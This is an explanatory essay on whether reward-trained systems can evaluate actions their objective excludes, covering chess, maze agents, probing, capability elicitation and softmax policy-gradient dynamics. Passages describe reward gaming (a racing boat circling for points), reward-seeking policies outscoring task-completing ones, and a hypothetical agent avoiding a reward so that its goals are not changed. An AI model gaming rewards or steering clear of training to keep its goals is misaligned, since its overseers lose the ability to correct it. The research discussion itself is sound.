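# Can a system trained by reward evaluate moves its objective excludes?

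## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high scores become more common. In chess, the score can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Over many games, the program becomes more likely to play moves like those that came before wins. Suppose a program trained only this way reaches a position where one legal move gives up the queen, the strongest piece, for nothing immediate in return. Such moves nearly always lose, so training has pushed the program away from them, but this one forces checkmate six moves later. The question is whether the program can give this move a value close to its true worth.

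Some writers think that a system trained by reward cannot judge the actions its reward excludes, in chess or well beyond it, because nothing inside the system represents their worth. The argument has no agreed wording, and its versions differ a good deal in strength. The strong claim is that *no trained policy can represent value for what its objective excludes*, a policy being the part of a system that picks actions. A single trained system that does represent such value would refute it. The weak claim is that some trained systems fail to, which one well-documented failure is enough to establish, but this is not very informative by itself. Most of what is worth knowing is which systems fail and on which actions.

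The argument for the strong claim is roughly as follows. Training changes a network only through the rewards its actions earn. Training does not support a distinction that never affected reward, and in a network of limited size, other distinctions will displace it. The worth of an excluded action never affected reward, so the trained network contains no information about it.

That argument is decent but has two weaknesses. First, a system can retain a distinction that the reward didn't directly favour, either because it is linked to one that training did favour or because the system learned it in earlier training on different material. Second, some excluded actions did affect reward. For example, a program that lost a thousand games after giving up its queen received a score each time.

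### Learning from reward

The vocabulary carries over from chess to other systems with little change. A *move* is any action a system can take at a decision point: a chess move, a step in a maze, a written answer. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to what the system did. The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up, usually the expected total reward, sometimes minus a penalty. The *policy* is the rule, for the systems at issue a neural network, that gives each available move a probability. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of move $a$ in situation $s$. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ over one game, the plain version of the objective is

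$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T].$$

For a chess program whose only reward is a point for winning, $J$ is its win rate.

The *action value* of a move, written $Q$, is the total reward to expect if the system makes that move now and follows a stated policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{total reward from } s \mid \text{make } a \text{ now, then follow } \pi].$$

The words "then follow $\pi$" mean that, even under the program's own objective, a move has no single value until the policy for later play is specified. The queen sacrifice that forces mate in six has an action value of 1 for a policy that finds the next five moves, but close to 0 for one that plays aimlessly after giving up the queen. Both values are correct, so a critic that scores the sacrifice at 0.05 may be accurate about a weak player.

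A *critic* is a network, or part of one, trained to predict future reward. The part that chooses moves is the *policy*. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that showed in 2017 that a network could learn chess by playing itself, has both. One output proposes moves, another predicts who will win, and a lookahead search uses both. Other systems have no critic, or use one during training and drop it afterwards. This affects what anyone can conclude from a system's behaviour, because the probability a policy gives a move is not an estimate of the move's value. If a policy gives the sacrifice one chance in a thousand, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether games with the sacrifice went badly or whether the random numbers at the start of training happened to put the move low and nothing since has raised it.

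Then there is the matter of where the data come from. In reinforcement learning the system mostly learns from its own samples, meaning the moves it actually made. In the simplest method, after each game, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

for every move made, where $R$ is the reward for the game and $b$ is a typical reward for comparison. Moves that preceded a better result than usual become more probable and the rest become less so. A move that the program never made has no term of its own in this sum. Its probability can still shift, since probabilities must add up to one, but the shift reflects what happened to other moves.

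If the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of one in a thousand and the position comes up a thousand times, the chance that the program never plays the sacrifice is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the probability is one in a million, that chance rises to 99.9%. The policy's *support* is the set of moves with probability above zero, which for the usual kinds of network includes every legal move. The *practical support* is the set of moves that turn up in a realistic number of samples, and it can be far smaller. The system has no direct evidence about what moves outside the practical support lead to, but it may have indirect evidence, because it uses the same weights for every position and what it learns from one sacrifice can carry over to another.

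### Internal geometry

The claim that a network has "nothing inside it" that represents a move's worth usually relies on the idea of the network's internal geometry. When a network processes a chess position, each unit in a given layer takes a numerical value. If the layer has five hundred units, their values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a five-hundred-dimensional space, where each chess position has its own point. Some directions in this space carry information because positions change in a regular way along them, such as from a cramped king to a safe one.

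Let $h$ be the point, and suppose that the critic's estimate depends only on $w \cdot h$, which measures how far the point lies along one direction $w$. Let $d$ be the difference between the points for the results of two moves. If $d = 0$, the layer's activity is the same for both results, so later parts of the network cannot use it to distinguish them. If $d$ is not zero but $w \cdot d = 0$, the critic scores the two results equally, but the layer's activity still differs between them, and a different readout could recover that difference.

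The strong claim needs something like $d = 0$ for every difference that the objective ignores, but the reward requires only $w \cdot d = 0$. Whether training also removes the unused differences is an empirical question. Researchers investigate it with a *probe*, a small model trained to estimate some quantity from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a *representation* in the full sense must also help produce the output, which takes more work to show.

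Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. AlphaZero's reward contained none of these values. A Chess.com article, *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, describes research that related such human concepts to AlphaZero's value function and tracked the weights of the pieces during training. For a while, AlphaZero's evaluations grew closer to the material evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written scoring function, but they moved away from it later in training.

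So a network can learn a standard that nobody put in the reward, and can then depart from the human version of it. If the strong claim means that a trained network contains only the reward, this is evidence against it. It is weaker evidence against the claim proper, because material is a good predictor of winning. The reward therefore favoured a network that kept track of material, and a queen's value was not excluded in the relevant sense.

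### What counts as excluded, and what counts as evaluating

An *excluded move* is one that the objective leads the system away from or does not score separately. There are at least four kinds. A move is *untried* if the system never sampled it, and *penalised* if the system sampled it and it scored low. It is *barred* if it is not among the available actions, like castling for a program trained on chess without castling. A move is *unscored* if it differs from the alternatives in a way the reward does not register. For example, a forced mate in three moves and a forced mate in thirty both earn one point.

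The strong claim treats untried, penalised and unscored moves as one case, although a system would misjudge them for different reasons. Too little data might explain why it misjudges an untried move, but not why it misjudges a penalised move on which it has thousands of results. More games would not help with unscored moves either, since every game returns the same number.

The boundaries blur in practice, as the queen sacrifice shows. Early in training, the program plays badly. It occasionally sacrifices its queen, follows up poorly, loses, and soon stops trying the move. By the time it plays well enough to make the sacrifice work, it no longer tries it, so the move's low score still reflects the penalties from its earlier, weaker play.

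"Evaluate" is equally ambiguous. It can mean *predicting the score* a move would get under the objective, which amounts to estimating its action value. It can mean *scoring by an outside standard*, meaning any measure of a move's worth other than the training reward, such as truth, the user's intent or, in chess, how much the move would teach a beginner. Or it can mean that either kind of score *guides choice*, so that the system moves differently because of it. A system may do one of these without the others. For example, a critic could rate the sacrifice at 0.9 while the policy still plays it only once in a million games.

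| Excluded move | Predict its score under the objective | Score it by an outside standard (value to a pupil) | Let a score guide choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untried:** a queen sacrifice that never occurred in training | Estimate that it wins seven games in ten | Rate it as a good lesson in attack | Play it for the first time because of the estimate |
| **Penalised:** a queen sacrifice that occurred often and lost | Estimate that it wins one game in ten | Rate it as a useful mistake to study | Play it in a lesson on refuting bad sacrifices |
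| **Barred:** castling, after training without it | Estimate how often it would win if the rules allowed it | Rate it as the clearest lesson in king safety | Castle once an operator restores the option |
| **Unscored:** mate in three when mate in thirty earns the same | Give both mates the same score | Rate the short mate as easier to follow | Pick the short mate although it earns nothing extra |

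The cells differ in difficulty. Critics are trained to do something close to predicting the score of a penalised move, so a strong claim that included that cell would be wrong about any system with a working critic. When the objective doesn't score the difference between two moves, prediction is trivial because the right answer is a tie. Predicting the score of a barred move requires an assumption about what the rules would be if the move were available, and two people could reasonably make different assumptions.

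The claim is strongest in the column on outside standards. The reward doesn't directly support a correct answer there, so any ability must come as a by-product or from another source. The last column needs careful reading, though. A program that rates a move as instructive and then plays a duller one that wins is doing what its training rewarded, so its choice is no evidence that it lacked the rating.

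### Where people have disagreed

The clearest argument for a limit of this kind comes from a commenter on an online AI alignment forum, in a debate over whether training strips a system of every aim except its reward. The commenter imagined taking MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, after it had become good at chess, and then changing the reward. The system would now receive 1 whenever it sent its king out unprotected into a line of enemy pawns, and 0 otherwise. A network trained on ordinary chess keeps its king covered and away from the centre, so it avoids even the positions that lead up to the rewarded one. Its self-play never reaches that position, and the value function has no examples to learn from. On this account, search doesn't help, because the same policy guides which lines the search samples, and the rewarded lines are a tiny fraction of those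 possible.

This was a thought experiment, and it doesn't quite fit the strong claim, because the new objective doesn't exclude the king's walk but rewards it alone. The system fails to find the move because it keeps its habits from the old objective and learns only from what it samples. The case therefore supports the weak claim for untried moves, with sampling as the cause. The commenter similarly concluded that the outcome of training depends on both the reward and the system's own behaviour during training, and that the two can diverge. Their second example was a boat-racing game in which the boat happens early on to circle in a lagoon and score points. Training reinforces the circling, and the boat then reaches the finish line too seldom for the reward for finishing to change its behaviour.

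The other party to that debate conceded the point about sampling but doubted that it would matter much for very capable systems. They argued that to become capable at all, a system would need an exploration policy broad enough to discover strange strategies, and that such a policy would usually find the missed opportunities.

A commenter made a similar argument, using the queen sacrifice as the example, in a different discussion about a proposal by the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own continuing experience. The commenter wrote that a researcher would be wrong to think that AlphaZero, having learned early on that losing the queen is bad, could never recognise the worth of a strategic queen sacrifice. The commenter granted that learning algorithms can get stuck, but argued that those that explore widely and keep learning tend to correct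 a mistaken estimate, because the agent acts on the estimate and revises it after receiving the reward. They made exceptions for irreversible actions and for states that the agent deliberately avoids.

The second exception is a large one, because self-correction works much better for overrated moves than for underrated ones. If a critic scores a bad move too high, the program plays it, loses, and lowers the estimate. If the critic scores a good move too low, as it might a queen sacrifice, the program does not play it and so gets no result that would raise the estimate. Whether AlphaZero overcomes this error depends on how much it explores and how well its network generalises from sacrifices that it did play. On that reading, the two commenters, who were not answering each other, disagree less than their examples suggest. Both hold that a system can learn the value of an untried move if it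 samples the move, but they differ over how often it will.

Exploration doesn't help a system evaluate moves that its reward doesn't score, and an objector in the same discussion made a similar point. The objector wrote that the brain's innate reward gives the same signal whether a person concludes that all sentient minds matter or only those of flesh and bone. The reward would therefore never correct an agent on this point, however much experience it had. The objector also worried about problems too hard for human evaluators to follow, where the people who give the reward cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

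Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", that generative AI is incapable of genuine discovery if it is trained only by supervised learning, meaning the imitation of examples. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to produce different options, test them, and keep what works. Image and language models readily produce variants but lack the test, so when a good novelty appears, "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost."

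On this account, a reward makes evaluation possible. The test can come from a person who picks the best of several generated images, or from a clear goal, such as a checkmate, a valid formal proof or a program that runs. The Decoder lists AlphaZero among the systems that Sutton credits with true creativity, along with AlphaGo, whose move 37 became famous, and the programming assistant Claude Code. The last example has drawn an objection from The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), which accepts the core of Sutton's argument but holds that his own counterexamples refute the part of his verdict that concerns language models. The objection seems fair against the broad version of the claim, but it does little to weaken the narrower version, which concerns models that do not evaluate their output as they run and does not rule out a language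 model with search, a verifier or reinforcement learning added.

Sutton's argument bears on the strong claim less directly than it first appears, because the test he describes can take place outside the network. A procedure that generates moves at random, plays them out and keeps the winners would satisfy all his conditions without any part of it estimating a move's value. His account also depends on variation to produce the untried move, and he worries that there may not be enough of it. In standard networks, much of the variation comes from the random initial weights, and over time the network can lose some of its ability to learn.

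Most importantly, the goal is the standard of evaluation in his examples. Checkmate shows whether a sacrifice won, but not whether the move would have taught a pupil anything. The Decoder leaves open how far such feedback loops can extend beyond programming, games and other tasks with a clear test, and most unscored differences fall outside those tasks.

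## What it means to lack a capacity to evaluate

It is hard to tell from a system's moves whether it estimates the value of the moves it doesn't make. For example, three trained agents might all always go left at a maze junction where the reward is 1 for going left, 0.8 for going straight and 0 for going right.

The *single-entry table* stores only the word "left" for this junction. The *value table* stores all three payoffs and takes the exit with the highest. The *planner* stores only the rules of the maze (where each exit leads and what is there) and recomputes the payoffs whenever it reaches the junction.

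Each agent earns 1 per visit, so $J(\pi) = 1$ for all three. More training of the simple kind wouldn't separate them either, because every visit returns $R = 1$, the typical reward $b$ is also 1, and an update proportional to $R - b$ is zero. The differences between the agents show only when something changes.

| Change after training | Single-entry table | Value table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
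| None | Left, earns 1 | Left, earns 1 | Left, earns 1 |
| Left closed | No stored answer | Straight, earns 0.8 | Straight, earns 0.8 |
| Left closed, payoffs of straight and right swapped | No stored answer | Straight, earns 0 | Right, earns 0.8 |

In the last row, the planner has received the new rules. The value table cannot store them, so a system that uses the table would have to go straight and earn nothing before it could lower the entry for that move.

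The strong claim is true of the single-entry table, which contains nothing about going straight, and false of the value table. For the planner, the answer depends on whether a value it can compute but doesn't store counts as represented. All three have the same reward and behave the same way, so we can't infer what an agent contains from its reward alone.

An argument for the strong claim therefore needs a further premise, perhaps about exploration or storage. The value table could have learned 0.8 only if the system sometimes went straight during training, or if it could infer the value from similar junctions. Whether limited storage favours the single-entry table depends on the maze. For a thousand junctions, the single-entry table needs a thousand entries and the value table needs three thousand, but the rules of a regular maze might take up less space than either.

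The values inside a network usually aren't labeled, so researchers have roughly four ways to test whether it can evaluate a move. From weakest to strongest, they are reading the value with a probe, changing the internal pattern and checking whether the output changes as predicted, eliciting the evaluation by prompting or a little training, and observing the evaluation guide choices unprompted.

### Reading the value off

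A probe needs many junctions, since at a single junction it could simply output 0.8 every time. Suppose the maze has a thousand, and a display at each exit gives a prize and a toll. The payoff is the prize minus the toll. A researcher records the network's activity $h$ at eight hundred junctions, fits

$$\hat{v} = w \cdot h + b$$

to the payoff for going straight, and checks the fit on the other two hundred. (Here $b$ is a constant in the probe, not the typical reward.) *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual linear probe in much the same way, except that the output is a set of probabilities over categories instead of a number.

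What the researcher hopes to find is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If going straight pays 0.8 at half the junctions and 0 at the rest, the uncertainty about its payoff is one bit. An internal state that always matches the payoff removes all of it, so $I = 1$ bit. The stored word "left" is the same at every junction and removes none, so $I = 0$.

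A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains enough information to compute the payoff, but not that the network computes it. A network could carry both displayed numbers forward, never subtract one from the other, and go left because of a single stored instruction. The probe would still score perfectly because it would do the subtraction itself.

Concern that a probe may learn the task itself was already growing when *Probing via Prompting* (2022) proposed a method that sharply limits what the probe can learn on its own. Under that limit, the language model GPT-2 still proved to encode the properties tested in five linguistic tasks, so the objection doesn't invalidate every probing result. A simple check in the maze would be to fit the same probe to the raw displays. If it does as well there, its success isn't evidence of what the network has computed.

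More complex probes may be more accurate, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* warns that they may find features the network does not use. There was also no settled way to interpret probing results in 2021, when *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* surveyed the method's problems.

A failed probe proves less than a successful one, because the value may be in another layer or in a form that a linear readout misses. A probe may also fail if it is applied before the planner has run its calculation. At that point the planner has no value for going straight, even though it is about to get the answer right. The planner can therefore fail this test and pass the last one, so the order of the four tests is only approximate.

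### Changing the pattern

The next test is to alter the suspected value and see whether the output changes as it should. In the value table, raising the entry for straight from 0.8 to 1.2 makes the agent go straight. Raising it only to 0.9 doesn't change the agent's move, because the entry for left is still higher, at 1. A researcher who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the entry had no effect.

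The prediction should be as specific as possible, because pushing hard enough on the part of a network that issues the command "straight" would also send the agent straight, which wouldn't show that anything in the network represented a payoff. If the pattern represents a value, the agent should switch to going straight when that value passes 1 with left open and when it passes 0 with left closed. A pattern that only triggers the movement need not cause the switch at those thresholds.

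Passing this test comes close to what philosophers require of a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong. Yetman similarly requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state plays a causal role in that behaviour. In his example, a traveller exploits a Toronto map's information about the streets by navigating with it, but not by using it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink, because that information plays no part in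 what the traveller does.

The use requirement could support the strong claim. Harding illustrates the criteria with an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a component represents a property when it carries correlational information that helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If information about an excluded move never contributed to any behaviour that training stabilised, it is hard to see how it could count as a representation. A successful probe would then have detected only leftover information.

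But this doesn't support the claim for every system. The system with the value table compares all three entries each time it chooses, so the entry for straight contributes to the rewarded behaviour even though straight is never chosen. Language models raise a different difficulty, which Harding also notes, because they are trained in more than one stage, with different objectives. Information never used to earn the latest reward may have been essential to an earlier task.

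The requirement that a representation can be wrong matters here because a bad evaluation is easily mistaken for a missing one. If a faulty record leaves the value table with 0.3 for going straight, the agent misjudges that exit but still has an estimate for it. Similarly, a critic that gives a winning queen sacrifice a score of 0.05 may be wrong about the move, but that is not evidence that it has no value for the move.

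Philosophers disagree about some of these cases. If the entry was correct during training and someone later closed the road, they may count the stale entry as a misrepresentation or attribute the failure to the changed environment. Yetman does not include the possibility of error in his four conditions, and he ties representation to robust behaviour rather than success. For example, a traveller who reads a map with the compass reversed is still using the map, even though they will reliably get lost.

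A negative result is again weaker than a positive one, because the researcher may have altered only one of several copies of the value, or the wrong part of the network. There is also a philosophical gap. Yetman offers his conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, and Harding calls the three criteria building blocks, not a definition. So although meeting them is good evidence that a representation exists, failing to meet them doesn't prove that there is none, as the strong claim would require.

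### Bringing the ability out

Some systems, such as language models, can answer questions, so a researcher could describe the junction to one and ask it to rank the three exits. One correct ranking proves little, because a random guess would be right one time in six.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a model's capacities in terms of its probability of solving a given task. Below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold $\delta$, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, results vary widely. The paper takes reliable success to show that the model has the features the task requires, rather than having made a lucky guess. But reliable success is not enough to show this, because a model that had memorised the answers would also succeed reliably.

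Harding and Sharadin (2024) address both problems in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If he has seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. On their conditional analysis, a model can do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, such as a style of prompt, in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

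They propose a behavioural test of "trying" that doesn't assume the model has intentions. The output should change when the input changes in a relevant way and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly, but it will also answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it wasn't adding. At the junction, raising the toll for going straight should eventually change the ranking, and repainting the walls should not.

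This analysis splits success rates into *access*, the chance that a system starts on a course of action, and *execution*, the chance that it completes it after starting. A model that starts on the right method once in a thousand attempts and then completes it nine times in ten succeeds on 0.09% of attempts. That score makes the model look incapable, although its execution is good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's preferences between outputs. Harding and Sharadin think that much of its effect is on what the model tries to do. They point out that the method makes few changes compared with earlier training, that its usual algorithms penalise large shifts, and that prompts or further training can often undo its effects. On their account, a model that has stopped producing hate speech usually keeps the ability to produce it.

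Their conditional account of ability has trouble with a model that no prompt could get to try. The model might still meet the condition, because it would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it has the ability. They mention a possible repair that counts only actions practically available to the model, and suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability the model gives it. With that repair, a model that gives an action too low a probability lacks the ability, however well it would perform the action.

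The distinction between general and specific abilities helps with less extreme cases. A baseball player may be able to hit home runs in general without being able to hit one on the next pitch. Likewise, if an operator adds a rule that forces the value table to go left, the agent keeps its general ability to compare exits but can't exercise it while the rule applies. Harding and Sharadin call such an ability masked, and give the example of a language model behind a perfect content filter. Conversely, Kevin could do well at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorised, even if he had no general ability to detect forgeries.

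A little extra training can substitute for a long search through prompts, but it may create the ability it was supposed to reveal. If someone writes 0.8 and 0 into the single-entry table, the table will then rank the exits correctly, which it couldn't do before. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained system as a new model. They take success after very little training as indirect evidence about the original model, and the computing power required might indicate how hard the ability was to bring out.

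The maze example shows a way to strengthen this evidence. If training on ten junctions lets a network rank the exits at the other 990, the ten examples can't have supplied all the answers, but they may have taught it to subtract tolls from prizes, which is easy to learn. Researchers should therefore give the same ten examples to a network that never had the original training. If that network does equally well, the ability came from the examples.

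The harder researchers try to elicit an ability without success, the stronger their evidence that the system lacks it, because it becomes less likely that another prompt would have worked. Many game-playing programs and maze agents can't take prompts at all. Harding and Sharadin leave open how to test for "trying" in models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, so for these systems researchers have to rely more on probes, interventions and changes to the environment.

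### Using the evaluation unprompted

The most demanding test is whether a system's choice depends on its evaluation when nobody has asked it to evaluate anything. If the left turn is closed and the agent goes straight, that is some evidence that it rates going straight above turning right, but a lookup table with the fallback "if left is closed, go straight" would do the same. Varying the rewards for the two remaining options across many junctions would distinguish the two cases, because the table would keep going straight even when turning right had the higher reward.

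Passing a test of unprompted choice shows that the evaluation is present, used and accessible under ordinary conditions. Failing it shows less than failing any of the other three tests. At the original junction, for example, the value table never goes straight, precisely because its values are correct. The test therefore needs a situation where having the evaluation would change which move is best.

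Inferring from a system's choices what it can evaluate requires an assumption about the goal of those choices, since a chess program that plays only to win will pass over a move that it rates as instructive.

### Whether the reward becomes the system's standard

The strong claim tends to assume that the reward becomes the system's own standard of worth, so the system must either regard a move the reward excludes as worthless or not consider it at all. A much-debated essay from the AI alignment community argues against that assumption for methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world.

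Suppose a person rewards an AI agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the network, strengthening whatever computation led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. This process doesn't require any computation about reward. The essay "Reward is not the optimization target" concludes that such agents will not come to pursue reward as their main goal. It also argues that a reward shouldn't be read as a statement of how good an outcome is, because its role is to shape the network.

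According to the essay, training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, so selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward. Suppose the left exit in the maze is the only one with a red sign. An agent that scores exits by redness goes left and gets a reward of 1 per visit, like the other three agents. If someone moves the sign to the right exit, where the reward is 0, this agent gives its highest score to a move that its training objective excludes.

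One critic objected that a capable system choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one trying to complete the task, because real reward signals are imperfect and the two aims sometimes diverge. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should then favour the reward-seeking system over time.

The essay's author replied with a case in which that version never gets the chance. An agent trained to collect raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, could cross a maze to reach a blueberry with a reward of 100. It predicts that eating the blueberry would change what it pursues, so it stays out of the maze and never gets the reward that would have changed it. Another commenter found it bizarre that an agent would predict this change and still stay away. The commenter argued that an agent that predicts a large update from the blueberry has in effect predicted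 a large reward, and expected EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, to get the blueberry.

That objection is a good one against the example, at least for systems that plan by predicted reward. It is much weaker against the general point that many kinds of internal computation are compatible with the same performance, which another participant described as a gap in what reward can identify. A separate response agreed with the essay's claims but preferred a narrower version, that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise reward. The author also conceded in 2025 that the original argument had missed how language models can learn to reason about reward from their earlier training on text, before reinforcement learning begins. The reward may then reinforce that reasoning.

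Neither side's view supports the strong claim. If a system chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward, it must estimate what the alternatives would earn, as the planner does for straight and right. It would then evaluate many penalised moves and perhaps some untried ones, though not necessarily by any standard other than reward. If reward does not become the system's standard, a move's low reward does not show how the system rates it. The system may rate the move highly, like the agent that scores exits by redness, or not rate it at all, like the single-entry table.

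### How the options are divided

An agent might group the three exits into fewer categories. If it distinguishes only "left" from "not left", and training tried straight and right equally often, its entry for "not left" settles near 0.4, the average of 0.8 and 0. That value is accurate for the category, but once left closes, it gives the agent no reason to prefer straight to right. A network that compresses its inputs can merge situations similarly.

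Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that for humans and similar agents, dividing up the possibilities is part of valuing. This division, called a *state space*, determines which options an agent compares and which circumstances it tells apart. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing dairy and meat matters, but she still plans lunch by asking which of the two to have. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different meal.

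Aronowitz opposes the view that an agent's values lie entirely in its reward system and that its state space at most reflects them. She accepts that this can be true of an artificial agent whose designer starts with the reward and then chooses the most useful state space, taking into account the computation required. For instance, a robot that trims a hedge maze needs to represent the height of the hedges, while one that walks through the maze can manage with a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's goal from its state space, but only because the designer derived the state space from the goal.

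Human divisions have other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz knows of no direct test for cases like Masha's, in which present divisions reflect past values. She infers that such cases occur from evidence that people store event boundaries in memory and that stored memories can be slow to update.

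A defender of the reward view could reply that Masha has secular values and an out-of-date way of sorting lunches. Aronowitz answers that this way of sorting carries information about value that the current reward doesn't determine, and that it has an intelligible history of its own, so it can't merely reflect the reward. She also discusses Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes but ignores visible coatings, which matter more to birds. If he consistently sorts the world this way, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds, while on the reward view he would count as caring about them fully but planning badly. His purchases fit both descriptions, so the case shows what her view implies better than it shows that the view is correct.

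Even without her conclusion about values, the argument shows that the tests are incomplete. A researcher who finds accurate values inside the left-or-not-left agent, and shows that they control its choices, has still not found an evaluation of going straight. However, a network might distinguish straight from right even though the reward never required it to, because it learned the distinction elsewhere, such as in earlier training on text. To evaluate going straight, it would then need only a way to score moves it already distinguished.

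## Mathematical reasons why the value of other moves can be lost

The agents at the maze junction had different contents because someone wrote them in. A trained network gets its contents from many updates, so the strong claim needs an argument that these updates erase the values of moves other than the favourite, or never supply them. There are several such arguments, and the simplest involves only a single decision.

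### Why a better move can gain more slowly

A policy network usually computes a raw number for each move, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the logit of move $a$. Adding 1 to it multiplies the move's odds against any other move by about 2.7. If each move earns a fixed reward $r(a)$, the objective is the average reward, $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. A small rise in $\theta_a$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

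$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big).$$

The push on a move's logit is its probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this formula. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the version for many situations, which also multiplies the push by how often the policy visits each situation.

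Suppose a policy already strongly favours move A, although C is better:

| Move | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0176 |
| B | 0 | 0.019 | −0.982 | −0.0187 |
| C | 2 | 0.001 | 1.018 | 0.0010 |

The average reward is 0.982. C has by far the largest advantage, but its logit rises about 17 times more slowly than A's because the system plays C only once in 1,000 tries. C's probability falls at first because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits. With a step size of 1, the first update cuts that probability by about 1.6%.

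B is the reason A gains despite being barely better than average. When the system plays B and gets no reward, the update lowers B's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so A's logit gains 980 times as much as C's. Averaged over all tries, B's failures contribute about 0.0183 to the push on A's logit, slightly more than the net push. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this effect self-trapping. If we remove B and give its probability to A, A's logit falls and C's rises from the first update.

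The effect compounds for a while. Each update leaves A more probable, which makes the next failure of B feed A even more exclusively. It ends when B has become rare enough. Under the condition that Mei and colleagues give for three moves, C is safely past the worst once

$$\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(B)} \ge \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{2\,(r(C)-r(A))} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and here the ratio starts at 1/19. If the system applied the exact formula with a step size of 1, C's probability would fall for roughly 900 updates, to about 3 in 10,000. C would then need around 2,700 more to overtake A.

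Small differences in a policy's starting probabilities can greatly affect how long training takes. Mei and colleagues use three moves with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially gives the worst move a 94% probability. If the best move starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training converges quickly. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy drifts towards the second-best move, and Mei and Osband count more than 7,000 updates before it escapes.

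Real training has to estimate the exact formula from samples. In the example, C turns up in only one try in 1,000 and contributes nothing to the rest. When it does turn up, one update with a step size of 1 raises its logit by about 1 and lowers A's by about 1, which multiplies C's odds by about seven. Learning about C therefore comes in rare jumps, and a chess position that occurs only a few hundred times in training may never produce one.

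This is a serious obstacle, but not necessarily a permanent one. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact updates the policy converges to the best move from any starting point, and that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. If all moves start out equally likely, the best move's probability never falls. However, the constant in front of $1/t$ can be enormous.

Learning can take far longer in problems with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs cases where the number of updates needed grows as the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards count. This holds even with exact updates and a favourable start. Having many possible moves can also slow learning. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) describes a problem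 in which a policy learning from recorded data stays at least 0.9 below the best achievable value for a time proportional to the number of moves. That delay is tolerable for the thirty or so legal moves in a typical chess position, but not for all possible written answers. These are worst cases, and we can't infer from them how often ordinary training resembles them.

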